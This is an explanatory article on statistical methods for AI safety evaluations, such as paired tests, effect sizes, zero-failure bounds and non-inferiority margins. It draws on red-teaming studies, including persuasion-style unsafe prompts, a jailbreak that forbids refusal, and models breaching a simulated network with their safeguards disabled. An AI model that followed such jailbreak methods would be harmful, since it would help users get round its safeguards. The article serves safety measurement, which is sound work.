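*Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* points out that Miller's intervals assume a sample size fixed in advance, whereas a Bayesian posterior remains valid when earlier results determine what to sample next. Its method samples each new response from the prompt expected to give the most information about how many prompts in a fixed set have a success rate above a chosen threshold. On two benchmarks for agents, this took 43% to 44% fewer responses than sampling every prompt equally. On the 100 harmful prompts, it took no fewer responses at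 a threshold of 95%, because the model refused nearly all of them almost every time, but 54% to 84% fewer at thresholds of 80% or lower. A valid posterior does not limit false alarms, however. If two models are equally safe, a team that keeps sampling until the posterior strongly favours one will announce a difference more often than the stated probability suggests.

A stopping rule cannot correct for repeating runs on the same prompts when more prompts are needed. Suppose two models each respond unsafely half the time to 10% of prompts, but to different prompts. They are equally safe overall, yet on a given sample of 500 prompts their true rates of unsafe responses will typically differ by about one percentage point. With enough repeated runs, even a correct sequential test will detect that difference, but it would be wrong to conclude that one model is safer overall.

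### What settles the choice

The choice between repeating runs and adding prompts depends partly on the claim being tested. To test "The update fixed these 40 known jailbreaks", an evaluator needs to run those 40 prompts repeatedly. Testing "An attacker with ten attempts will usually fail" takes about ten responses to each prompt, or enough to extrapolate to ten, and then as many prompts as the budget allows. The claim "The new model is safer on requests like these" doesn't determine the number of responses per prompt, so that number depends on the variance between and within prompts and on the costs of adding prompts and repeating runs.

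A small pilot can estimate the variances. The evaluator sends each prompt twice and counts the prompts that get one safe and one unsafe response. A prompt with an unsafe-response probability of *p* splits this way with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), so *W* is half the share of prompts that split. Subtracting *W* from the total variance of a single response gives *V*. In the 500-prompt example, about 5% of prompts would split, which gives 0.025 for *W* and 0.0475 − 0.025 = 0.0225 for *V*. In a simulation by Wang with 100 questions and five runs, estimating the run-to-run variance from the five total scores alone, instead of from the labels for each question, gave about 500 times the sampling variance.

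Zhou and colleagues then show how to divide a budget. If a new prompt costs *c*ₚ and a response costs *c*ᵣ, including the judge's label, testing *n* prompts with *K* responses each costs *n*(*c*ₚ + *Kc*ᵣ). The standard error for a given budget is smallest when

*K* = √(*Wc*ₚ/(*Vc*ᵣ)).

With the coding data, repetition becomes worthwhile once a new problem costs more than about 3.5 times as much as a response. Five responses per problem are ideal when a new problem costs about 88 times as much as a response, but the exact number is not critical. If problems actually cost ten times that, using five responses would make the interval only 1.3% wider than the best design would. If they cost a tenth of it, the interval would be 9% wider.

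If having an expert write and check each prompt costs 100 times as much as a response, the formula gives between ten and eleven responses per prompt in the 500-prompt example. Ten responses to each of the 500 prompts give a standard error of 0.71 points. The same money would pay for one response to each of about 545 prompts, with a standard error of 0.93 points. If the prompts come free from a large log of real conversations, one response to each is best.

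To compare two models, the evaluator should use the variances of the difference between them. For the models above with the same risky prompts, *W*/*V* rises from about 1 to 54. The formula then gives about seven responses per prompt, even if a new prompt costs no more than one response from each model. If the models have no risky prompts in common, it gives one response per prompt.

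## Which test and effect size suit safe-or-unsafe outcomes

Most safety evaluations label each response safe or unsafe, so comparing two models means comparing two counts. Which test to use depends mainly on whether both models received the same prompts, and which effect size to report depends on what the developer wants to claim.

A January 2025 comparison of two now-old models illustrates both choices. In *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1*, Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues (2025) sent 1,260 unsafe prompts to both a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3-mini and a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. Their tool ASTRAL had written three prompts for every combination of six writing styles, five persuasion techniques and 14 categories of harm. GPT-3.5 judged the responses, and the researchers checked those it had not labelled safe. They confirmed 15 unsafe responses from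 o3-mini (1.19%) and 151 from DeepSeek-R1 (11.98%).

Arrieta and colleagues call the difference significant, but they report no statistical test and describe no repeated runs. Readers can run a test themselves using the published counts.

### Different prompts: Fisher's exact test

Fisher's exact test is designed for independent samples, such as when each model receives its own random set of prompts. For 15 and 151 unsafe responses out of 1,260 each, its p-value is below 10⁻³⁰.

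Both models answered the same prompts, so the two samples are not independent. Fisher's test ignores this pairing, which usually makes it too cautious.

### The same prompts: McNemar's test

McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, uses the pairing. It sorts the prompts into four groups:

| | o3-mini unsafe | o3-mini safe |
|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek-R1 unsafe** | *a* | *b* |
| **DeepSeek-R1 safe** | *c* | *d* |

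DeepSeek-R1 has *a* + *b* unsafe responses and o3-mini has *a* + *c*, so the gap is *b* − *c*. Prompts on which the models agree do not affect it. If the models are equally safe overall, each prompt on which they disagree is equally likely to count against either one, like a coin toss. The exact version of the test calculates the probability of a split at least as uneven as *b* against *c* in *b* + *c* tosses. Each toss adds 1 to the gap or subtracts 1, so the gap has a variance of *b* + *c*, which leads to the large-sample statistic

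(*b* − *c*)²/(*b* + *c*).

When there is no real difference, this exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time.

*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives a small example in which two methods attempt the same 20 tasks. They have the same outcome on 11 tasks, while the new method alone succeeds on eight and the old method alone on one. The exact paired test gives a p-value of 2 × (1 + 9)/2⁹, or 0.039. Fisher's test on the totals, 15 successes against 8, gives 0.054, so ignoring the pairing would make the result non-significant at the conventional 0.05 level.

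McNemar's test allows the two models' results on the same prompt to be related, but it assumes that different prompts are independent. *SudoBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents act only on authorised requests, warns against pooling results from several models on the same scenarios. Pooling would count each scenario once per model and make the p-value too small.

The test also needs a single label per prompt from each model. If each model gives several responses per prompt, the evaluator can average their labels and use Miller's paired differences instead.

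### A bound from the published totals

Arrieta and colleagues do not give the number of prompts on which both models failed, so *a* is unknown. It must lie between 0 and 15, because o3-mini failed only 15 times. Whatever its value, *b* − *c* is 151 − 15, or 136, and *b* + *c* is 166 − 2*a*. McNemar's statistic is therefore

136²/(166 − 2*a*).

McNemar's statistic is smallest, at 136²/166 or about 111, if the two models never failed on the same prompt. It is largest, at 136, if DeepSeek-R1 failed on every prompt that o3-mini failed on. Even at the smallest value, the exact p-value is below 10⁻²⁸.

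The same reasoning gives a confidence interval for the gap of 10.8 percentage points. With *n* prompts, its paired standard error is

√([(*b* + *c*)/*n* − ((*b* − *c*)/*n*)²]/*n*),

which is at most 0.98 points here. The 95% interval is then 8.9 to 12.7 points.

These figures could overstate the evidence because some prompts are related. If the three prompts for each combination of style, persuasion and harm were perfect copies of one another, the variance would triple and the statistic would fall to 37, still far above 3.84. Prompts in the same category of harm may also be related. DeepSeek-R1 gave at least three unsafe responses in every category. The same team's earlier report, *Early External Safety Testing of OpenAI's o3-mini* (Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues, 2025), found that o3-mini gave at most two in 11 categories and exactly three in each of the remaining three categories. DeepSeek-R1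 therefore did worse in at least 11 categories and better in none. A sign test that treats each category as one observation gives a p-value of 0.001 or less.

The choice of prompts therefore does not explain the gap. The lack of repeated runs does not explain it either, because the disagreements that McNemar's test counts already arise partly from chance in the responses. *Safety Game* (2025) applies McNemar's test to methods that always give the same output, so all the uncertainty comes from the choice of test questions. DeepSeek-R1 ran at a temperature of 0.8, so some of its failures would probably not recur on a second run, but others would occur instead.

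The earlier report also gives some direct evidence that o3-mini's low rate was not due to chance. The model gave 8 and 9 unsafe responses on two other sets of 1,260 prompts each, and 55 (0.9%) on a newer set of 6,300.

Totals are less conclusive in small studies. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) uses a rank test for graded scores and McNemar's test for answers that changed under pressure. For bias, it uses Fisher's test to compare 13 biased results out of 40 with 4 out of 40, which gives a p-value of 0.027. If both models faced the same 40 cases, the exact McNemar p-value would be between 0.004 and 0.049, depending on how many cases produced biased results from both models.

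Publishing the disagreements removes this uncertainty. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (Smytzek, Eberlein and colleagues, 2026) tests whether extra information about a software fault helps AI agents repair it. For one agent, the number of repaired faults rose from 168 to 201 out of 300. The paper reports that this agent gained 43 repairs and lost 10, an improvement of 11.0 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 6.7 to 15.7 from a bootstrap that kept the pairs together. It also repeats many of the runs and compares each run with the extra information against each run without it. A safety comparison could likewise report how many prompts only the old model failed on and how many only the new one did.

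### The Mann–Whitney test on labels, scores and runs

With 1,260 labels from each model, the Mann–Whitney U test compares 1,587,600 pairs. Only DeepSeek-R1's response is unsafe in 187,995 of them, and only o3-mini's is unsafe in 16,635. The remaining 87% are ties, so A12 is just 0.554. Cliff's delta, which equals the difference in unsafe rates for binary labels, is 0.108.

When outcomes can only be safe or unsafe, the U test adds nothing to simpler tests. Its exact version is the same as Fisher's exact test, and its large-sample version is practically the same as the standard chi-squared test for two proportions. The U test also ignores the pairing between outcomes.

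The U test is more useful when a judge grades how harmful each response is. Arrieta and colleagues thought that DeepSeek-R1's unsafe responses were more severe than o3-mini's, many of which were borderline. They acknowledge that this was subjective, and they did not assign severity scores that could be tested.

Even with severity scores, the U test can miss a difference in severity if most responses are safe. Suppose two models each give 100 responses to separate prompts, and 90 of each model's responses score 0. The other ten score 1 for the first model and 4 for the second. The second model's average severity is four times as high, but A12 is only 0.505 and the U test gives a p-value of about 0.8. Fisher's test on the number of responses scoring 4, ten against none, gives a p-value of 0.0015. Evaluators who grade severity should also compare the rates of severe responses.

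A third option is to apply the U test to the unsafe-response rates from repeated runs of the whole prompt set. With ten runs of each model and rates near those observed, A12 would almost certainly be 1 instead of 0.554, for the same reason as in Ortin's coding study. The p-value would be about 0.00001.

### Why "negligible" can be misleading

Researchers often translate effect sizes into words. Vargha and Delaney suggested that an A12 of 0.56 is small, 0.64 medium and 0.71 large. These values correspond to two normal distributions whose means are about 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 standard deviations apart, the thresholds that the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed for differences between means (Cohen's *d*). On this scale, the gap between o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 is negligible. Other measures give different labels to the same counts:

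| Measure | Value | Usual label |
|---|---|---|
| A12 | 0.554 | Negligible (below 0.56) |
| Cliff's delta | 0.108 | Negligible (below 0.147) |
| Cramér's V | 0.22 | Small (0.1 to 0.3) |
| Odds ratio, converted to Cohen's *d* | 1.34 | Large (above 0.8) |

Cramér's V measures association on a scale from 0 to 1. For two yes-or-no variables, it is the square root of the chi-squared statistic divided by the number of responses. *LatentMD* (2026) uses it to compare nine models on a pass-or-fail formatting test, and describes 0.01 as negligible and 0.61 as very large.

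The labels for A12 work badly for rare failures because they depend on the absolute difference between failure rates. A difference is labelled negligible unless A12 reaches 0.56, which requires a gap of 12 percentage points. If one model never failed and another failed on 11% of harmful prompts, the difference would be labelled negligible. The same is true whenever both models fail less than 12% of the time, even if one fails many times more often than the other.

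None of these thresholds depends on the type of harm. A difference of one percentage point in how often a model is mildly rude may not matter, but the same difference in how often it gives usable help with building a weapon could be a reason not to release it. A developer should instead compare the confidence interval with the size of difference that matters for that harm.

### What no test can repair

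A tiny p-value rules out chance as the explanation for the gap, but it doesn't rule out other differences in how the two models were tested. OpenAI's service rejected 565 of the 1,260 prompts (44.8%) for violating its policy, and Arrieta and colleagues counted all of these as safe. They say a safeguard apparently stopped these prompts before they reached o3-mini. DeepSeek-R1 ran on the researchers' own server without such a filter. The study therefore compared a filtered service with an unfiltered model, and the researchers acknowledge that their o3-mini result describes OpenAI's whole system.

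O3-mini responded unsafely to 15 (2.2%) of the 695 prompts that got through the filter. Without the filter, it would have matched DeepSeek-R1's total only if it had also responded unsafely to 136 (24%) of the blocked prompts, a rate 11 times that for the prompts that got through. It could have done so, since the blocked prompts were probably more dangerous than average, but it may well have refused most of them. The team's earlier report recommended rerunning the blocked prompts if OpenAI released the model without the filter.

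*Scam2Prompt* (2025) shows how much a filter can affect a comparison between models. It gave seven models 1,377 ordinary programming requests and checked whether their code contained links to scam sites. When blocked requests counted as safe, Gemini 2.5 Pro produced malicious code for 12.9% of requests and GPT-5 for 22.0%. GPT-5 failed and Gemini did not on 216 requests, and the reverse happened on 91, which gives a McNemar statistic of 50.9. On the 637 requests for which all seven models completed code, Gemini's rate was 22.3% and GPT-5's was 25.6%, and the statistic fell to 3.17, with a p-value of about 0.075.

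Part of that fall comes from the smaller sample, but the gap itself also shrank from 9.1 to 3.3 points. A 95% interval for the gap on the shared requests runs from about −0.3 to 6.9 points, so the paper's description of the two models as effectively tied on those requests is too strong. The full set is better for comparing the products people use, and the shared set, which leaves out blocked requests, is better for comparing the code that the models write.

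The hand-checking in the o3-mini study was also one-sided. The researchers reviewed 24 responses from o3-mini and 164 from DeepSeek-R1 that GPT-3.5 had labelled unsafe or unknown. They skipped those labelled safe because there were too many, so they could remove false alarms but not find missed failures. This left 671 of o3-mini's responses and 1,096 of DeepSeek-R1's unchecked, excluding the blocked prompts.

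Unsafe responses that GPT-3.5 missed are unlikely to explain the whole gap. If it missed none of DeepSeek-R1's, it would have had to miss 136 of o3-mini's, a fifth of o3-mini's unchecked responses, to explain it. A smaller error could still change the ratio. If 2% of each model's unchecked responses were really unsafe, the totals would be about 28 for o3-mini and 173 for DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 would then have about six times as many unsafe responses instead of ten, while the difference in rates would rise only from 10.8 to 11.5 percentage points.

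The DeepSeek model also differed from the one most people mean by DeepSeek-R1. Arrieta and colleagues ran the "70b" version through Ollama, a program for running models on one's own hardware. Ollama's catalogue lists this version as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B. It derives from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, according to a model card reproduced in DeepInfra's *DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B*. DeepSeek trained it further on samples prepared with the full DeepSeek-R1. The full model has 671 billion parameters, according to NVIDIA's *deepseek-ai / deepseek-r1*, and a different architecture.

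The smaller model's safety depends partly on Meta's training and partly on DeepSeek's further training. The result is evidence about this distilled model, and even a larger sample of prompts would not have shown how safe the full DeepSeek-R1 was.

### Choosing an effect size

The four measures respond differently to the same change in rates. The first row of this table uses the January 2025 counts, and the other two are invented.

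| Unsafe-response rates | Difference (points) | Risk ratio | Odds ratio | A12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2% and 12.0% | 10.8 | 10.1 | 11.3 | 0.554 |
| 40.0% and 50.8% | 10.8 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 0.554 |
| 0.01% and 0.10% | 0.09 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0.500 |

The risk difference, one rate minus the other, is easy to convert into a number of extra unsafe responses. It is also easy to calculate from paired results and, as the missed-failure example shows, changes fairly little when a few labels are wrong. However, small differences can look unimportant. In the last row, the difference is only 0.09 percentage points, but over a million requests the less safe model would give 1,000 unsafe responses and the safer model 100.

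The risk ratio, one rate divided by the other, makes that tenfold difference obvious. It suits rare failures and claims such as "the update cut unsafe responses by 90%". However, it can be very uncertain when the smaller count is low. For o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, the 95% interval runs from about 6 to 17. The ratio also depends on which outcome the evaluator counts. DeepSeek-R1 was ten times as likely as o3-mini to respond unsafely, but o3-mini was only 1.12 times as likely as DeepSeek-R1 to respond safely. A developer could choose whichever ratio sounds better, so the two rates should always appear next to the ratio.

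The odds ratio avoids this last problem. Counting safe responses instead of unsafe ones changes it from 11.3 to 1/11.3, which expresses the same difference. Odds ratios are also convenient when the analysis adjusts for prompts or categories of harm, because logistic models produce them directly. However, readers may mistake them for risk ratios. The two are close when failures are rare, but if one model fails on 60% of prompts and another on 90%, the risk ratio is 1.5 and the odds ratio is 6.

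Paired data have a second odds ratio, *b*/*c*, which *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports with a confidence interval beside McNemar's test. This ratio uses only the prompts on which the models disagree, so it can differ greatly from the odds ratio of the overall rates. For o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, it would be 151/15, or about 10, if the models never failed on the same prompt, 139/3, or about 46, if they failed together on 12 prompts, and infinite if they failed together on 15. In *LatentMD*, one way of requesting a formatted document failed alone on 4,509 prompts and the other failed alone on four, a ratio of 1,127. Two more prompts in the smaller group would have reduced the ratio to about 750 but hardly changed the difference in rates.

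A12 puts yes-or-no labels, severity scores and times on a single scale, which helps in a study that uses all three. For yes-or-no labels, it only repeats the risk difference in a form that is harder to interpret. The odds ratio for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 (187,995 divided by 16,635) uses the same pairs of responses as A12 but leaves out the ties. Because 87% of the pairs are ties, A12 is close to 0.5 while the odds ratio is above 11.

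For a safety claim based on two counts, the best default is to report both rates and the risk difference with its interval, and to add the risk ratio when failures are rare. Other claims need a different combination:

| Claim | Test | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Users will see fewer unsafe responses (same prompts) | McNemar's | Risk difference, with the counts *b* and *c* |
| Users will see fewer unsafe responses (different prompts) | Fisher's | Risk difference |
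| An update made a rare failure much rarer | McNemar's or Fisher's, as above | Risk ratio, with both rates and counts |
| One model is safer after adjusting for prompt and harm category | Logistic model that accounts for repeated prompts | Odds ratio, converted back to rates |
| Responses are less severe, or attacks need more attempts | U test, or the signed-rank test for the same prompts | A12 or the matching paired measure, with rates of severe outcomes or success within a fixed limit |

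By this standard, the January 2025 result would read: "DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B gave confirmed unsafe responses to 12.0% of 1,260 shared prompts, and o3-mini behind OpenAI's filter did so for 1.2%, a difference of 10.8 percentage points (95% interval 8.9 to 12.7)."

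## Rare failures and claims that a model is no less safe

Fisher's and McNemar's tests are used to detect a difference between two models, but a developer who replaces a model often wants to claim that there is no important difference, or at least that the new model is no worse. OpenAI, for example, uses regression tests to check that GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks found in earlier rounds of testing. A non-significant p-value is not enough to show that the new model is no worse, because the models may be similar or the test may have been too small to tell them apart.

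Suppose an old model responds unsafely to 5% of harmful prompts and its successor to 10%. If each model receives 50 separate prompts, Fisher's test will show no significant difference about 94% of the time. With 1,000 prompts each, it will almost always show one. A developer who treats non-significance as evidence of equal safety can therefore make that conclusion more likely by using fewer prompts.

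*PresenceBench* (2026), which tests how language models adapt to a user's state, reports that responses fell below a minimum safety standard in 6 of 72 cases with an adaptation policy and in 1 of 72 without it. Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.116, but the 95% interval for the increase runs from −0.6 to 15.7 percentage points. With an interval this wide, the paper is right not to claim that the policy makes responses either less safe or safer.

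### What zero failures can show

Many safety tests find no failures at all. If a model responds unsafely with probability *p* to each of *n* independent prompts, the chance of a clean result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* for which this chance is 5%, since any higher rate would produce a clean result even less often. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

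For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so the limit is about 3/*n*. Finding no unsafe responses on 100 prompts rules out rates above about 3%, and finding none on 1,000 prompts rules out rates above about 0.3%. At a rate of 0.3%, a model would give about 3,000 unsafe responses to a million similar requests. Ruling out rates above 0.01% takes about 30,000 prompts.

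Doctors know this formula as the rule of three. According to *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026), Eypasch and colleagues urged them in 1995 to report an upper limit on the rate of any complication that had not yet occurred. Developers could do the same when a system card reports a rate of exactly 0% without a range. A Bayesian interval with a uniform prior gives almost the same limit. The upper limit of a two-sided 95% interval is higher, at about 3.7/*n*, because the chance of error on each side is only 2.5%.

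The limit also assumes that the judge catches every unsafe response. If the judge catches 80% of them and flags nothing, the result rules out only true rates above 3.75/*n*.

Kaur calculates how much a clean result, meaning a test with no failures, should change someone's mind about a model's failure rate. With 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a model that fails 0.1% of the time has a 59% chance of a clean result, and one that fails 0.05% of the time has a 77% chance. A clean result therefore reduces the odds in favour of the higher rate by only 23%. If the two possible rates are 1% and 0.5%, it reduces those odds about 14-fold. Kaur concludes that benchmarks of ordinary size can be informative about common harms but not about very rare ones. If the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000 and the lower rate is half that, even 100,000 clean responses would reduce the odds by less than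 half.

### A thousand responses to one prompt

Repeated responses to a single prompt give much weaker assurance than the same number of responses to different prompts. Suppose a model always responds unsafely to 1% of prompts and never to the rest. An evaluator who picks one prompt at random and samples 1,000 responses to it has a 99% chance of seeing no failure. That chance falls to about 1 in 23,000 if the evaluator instead sends 1,000 random prompts once each.

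If an evaluation finds no failures, 3/*n* is a valid upper limit on the average failure rate, where *n* is the number of prompts, however the failures are spread over the prompts. A prompt with unsafe probability *p* produces no failure in *K* responses with probability (1 − *p*)^*K*, which is never more than 1 − *p*. If the average of *p* over all prompts is μ, the chance of seeing no failures on *n* random prompts is therefore at most (1 − μ)^*n*. With ten responses to each of 100 prompts, the limit is 3%. An evaluator could count all 1,000 responses and claim 0.3% only by assuming that every prompt is equally risky.

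The right *n* is not always clear from published results. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) audited zero or near-zero results from AI developers. OpenAI's result came from repeated attempts at one task. Anthropic's total was a count of tasks, each attempted 30 times, and in Google's Gemini report each task allowed between 5 and 30 attempts. According to the audit, a 0% reported without a sample size or rounding rule may not be an exact zero, since two failures in 500 round to 0%. The audit covered only the earliest qualifying document from each developer, so it does not show how common these practices are.

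### Detecting a halved failure rate

Comparing two rare failure rates takes far more data than putting a limit on one. To have 80% power at the 5% level, the true gap between two models must be about 2.8 standard errors, which is 1.96 for the significance threshold plus 0.84 for the power. If each model receives *n* separate prompts, this requires

*n* = 2.8² × [*p*_A(1 − *p*_A) + *p*_B(1 − *p*_B)]/(*p*_A − *p*_B)².

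For failure rates of 0.1% and 0.2%, the term in square brackets is 0.002995 and the squared gap is 0.000001, so *n* is about 23,500 for each model. On average, the safer model would fail about 24 times and the other about 47 times. With 1,000 prompts each, the models would average one and two failures, and Fisher's test would detect the difference less than 1% of the time.

Halving both models' failure rates roughly doubles the number of prompts needed to tell them apart. Distinguishing 1% from 2% takes about 2,300 prompts per model, while distinguishing 0.01% from 0.02% takes about 235,000. Sending both models the same prompts can reduce the number needed. In the best case, the safer model fails only on prompts where the other also fails, and McNemar's test needs about 7,900 prompts to distinguish 0.1% from 0.2%. If the models fail on different prompts, pairing reduces the number by almost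 nothing.

### Testing for "no worse"

A non-inferiority test requires the developer to provide evidence for the claim that a new model is no less safe than the old one. Its null hypothesis is that the new model is worse by at least a stated margin. The developer fixes the margin before collecting the results, then calculates a confidence interval for the increase in the unsafe-response rate. If the interval's upper limit is below the margin, the developer rejects the null hypothesis.

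For example, a developer might decide before testing that an increase of less than one percentage point in the rate of unsafe responses is acceptable. Both models answer the same 4,000 independent prompts. The old model responds unsafely to 200 (5.0%) and the new one to 208 (5.2%). On 84 prompts only the new model's response is unsafe, and on 76 only the old model's is. The paired standard error is √160/4,000, or 0.32 points, so the 95% interval for the increase runs from −0.4 to 0.8 points. The upper limit is below one point, so the new model is non-inferior by this standard.

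The same percentages lead to different conclusions with smaller and larger tests:

| Shared prompts | 95% interval for the increase (points) | McNemar's test | Non-inferior, with a one-point margin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −1.0 to 1.4 | No significant difference | Not shown |
| 4,000 | −0.4 to 0.8 | No significant difference | Yes |
| 40,000 | 0.004 to 0.4 | New model significantly worse | Yes |

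McNemar's test leads to the same conclusion with 1,000 and 4,000 prompts, but only the 4,000-prompt results support the claim that the new model is not worse by more than the margin. With 40,000 prompts, the results clearly show that the new model is a little less safe, though by less than the developer had decided to tolerate. A developer who reported only that the model was "non-inferior" would be hiding this decrease in safety.

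Researchers also need to fix the confidence level in advance. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses the upper limit of a 95% interval, which corresponds to a one-sided test at the 0.025 level. Other studies use a 90% interval, which makes the test easier to pass. With 2,000 prompts in the example, the upper limit would be 1.08 points with a 95% interval and 0.94 with a 90% interval, so the verdict would depend on which one was used.

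Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues (2026), in *SafeStart*, applied a non-inferiority test to refusals in models that send each token through a few of many subnetworks, called experts. Running fewer experts makes a model faster, but it raised the rate of harmful answers by 5.8 to 21.4 percentage points on three models, measured on 889 held-out requests combined with a jailbreak that forbids refusal. The SafeStart method runs the usual number of experts for the prompt and the first eight tokens of the response, then fewer after that, which reduced the increase to between 0.6 and 2.6 points.

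The researchers set a three-point margin before generating the responses and required the upper limit of a 90% paired interval to be below it. All three observed increases were below three points, but only two of the three models passed, because the third model's interval reached the margin. Three points is a generous margin, equivalent to about 27 extra harmful answers in 889 requests. A much tighter margin would have needed more prompts. On the 472 prompts of the main experiment, rerunning an unmodified model with the prompts in a different order changed its rate by up to 2.75 points.

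### Who sets the margin

*Confidence Is Not a Promise* defines the margin as the largest difference that does not matter in practice, and notes that medical regulators require researchers to fix it before seeing the data. For a safety test, a developer can choose the margin based on how the model will be used. If the developer expects 100,000 harmful requests a month and can accept at most 200 extra unsafe responses to them, the margin is 0.2 percentage points. If the two models are equally safe and disagree on 4% of prompts, a test with that margin needs about 78,000 prompts for 80% power, compared with about 3,100 for a margin of one percentage point.

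Developers have an incentive to choose a wide margin, because the test then needs fewer samples and is easier to pass. A margin set or approved by a regulator, or by a safety team with no stake in the release date, would be more convincing.

Precedent from another field is a weak justification for a margin. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) puts its own margin in context by citing medical trials, including one of shorter and lower-dose antibiotic treatment for children with pneumonia. The margin in that trial was eight points, and the observed difference was 0.1, with a 90% interval from −3.8 to 3.9. Eight points may be reasonable for that treatment, but that is little help in deciding how many extra answers to dangerous requests are acceptable.

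A margin in percentage points can also be far too loose for rare failures. If the old model fails 0.1% of the time, a one-point margin would allow a new model that fails ten times as often. A limit on the ratio of the two rates is better, such as requiring the new rate to be less than 1.5 times the old one, although testing this takes very large samples.

Choosing the margin after seeing the results defeats its purpose, because anyone can find a margin just wide enough to pass. *PRISM* (2026), a study of interventions on models that use software tools, tried a seven-point margin that a reviewer suggested after the main results were known. All five intervals fell inside it, but the paper labels the result exploratory. A useful check is to report which other margins would give the same verdicts. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) does this for coding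 ability, and reports that its verdicts with a three-point margin would be the same for any margin from 2.6 to 3.1 points. That range is narrow, so a slightly different margin could change the verdicts.

Safety can decline slowly over several releases even when the margin is sensible. If each of five releases is 0.8 points less safe than the one before and passes a test with a one-point margin, the fifth is four points less safe than the starting model. Medical statisticians call this biocreep. Developers can guard against it by also comparing each release with a fixed earlier model.

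### Twelve successes in twelve runs

When every run succeeds, the zero-failure formula can be used to put a lower bound on the success rate. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network in every completed run. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the counts as 12 of 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra.

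If each run succeeds with probability *q*, the chance of 12 successes is *q*¹². Setting this equal to 0.05 gives a one-sided 95% lower limit of 0.05^(1/12), or 78%, for GPT-6.2 Astra. The limit for GPT-6 Astra is 76%. The two-sided 95% intervals are 73.5% to 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 71.5% to 100% for GPT-6 Astra. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra. Leaving that run out is reasonable if the fault had nothing to do with the model's progress. Counting it as a failure would lower GPT-6 Astra's one-sided limit to 66%.

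A dozen runs are enough here because the gap from the older model is so large. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. Even if it had made only three attempts, comparing those three failures with 12 successes in 12 runs would give a p-value of 0.002 on Fisher's test.

Both Astra models have a 100% success rate, so time and cost are more informative for comparing them. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The widely quoted time of 5 hours 18 minutes is from GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, so it is a poor guide to a typical one.

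The models attacked the same network in every run, so the runs are like repeated responses to one prompt. The intervals describe how reliably the models would succeed on that network again, and one network is far too small a sample for an interval about networks in general. The intervals also apply only to the test conditions. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team responded to the attacks, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended.

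Thesis9 quotes the institute's description of the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". That is a fair description of what the models can do in such an environment, because a single success shows that a break-in is possible. But their success rate against defended networks could be much lower than the rate in these results.

### Forecasting failures before they happen

A test can have no failures even when some of its queries could have produced a harmful response. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each query was to produce such a response, even if that probability was tiny. In most experiments, they chose a specific harmful output and calculated its probability from the model's token probabilities instead of sampling millions of responses.

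They then study how the highest probabilities grow with the number of queries. Let *Q*(*n*) be the probability exceeded by only one query in *n*. Extreme value theory suggests that, in many cases, −ln(−ln *Q*(*n*)) increases linearly with ln *n* when *n* is large. They fit this line to the ten riskiest queries in a small test and extend it to the number of queries expected in deployment.

For example, suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a probability of about 10⁻⁸ of producing the harmful output, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of about 10⁻⁴. The exponent halves when the number of queries increases tenfold. If the line continues, the riskiest query in 10,000 will have a probability of 10⁻², and the riskiest in 100,000 a probability of 10⁻¹. Sampling one response to each of the first 1,000 queries would almost certainly find no failure, even though the forecast for 100,000 queries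 includes one that produces the harmful output one time in ten.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models that are now old. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close. The average error was still a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been much further off. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give false reassurance. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard distribution to all the queries.

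In a smaller test closer to ordinary use, the researchers sampled whole responses and searched them for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether the riskiest query would succeed more than half the time.

The method assumes that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, so it may fail if attackers change tactics. Jones and colleagues also made forecasts for at most 1,000 times as many queries as they tested, whereas a popular chatbot may receive billions. They expect the method to work at larger scales but did not test this.

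### The average or the worst case

Two models with the same average rate of unsafe responses can carry different risks. Suppose model A has a 0.1% chance of responding unsafely to any harmful prompt, while model B always responds unsafely to one harmful prompt in 1,000 and never to the others. Over a million varied harmful prompts, each model will give about 1,000 unsafe responses. But if someone finds a prompt that B always fails on and posts it online, anyone can use it and succeed every time. Someone attacking A would need 1,000 attempts on average for each success.

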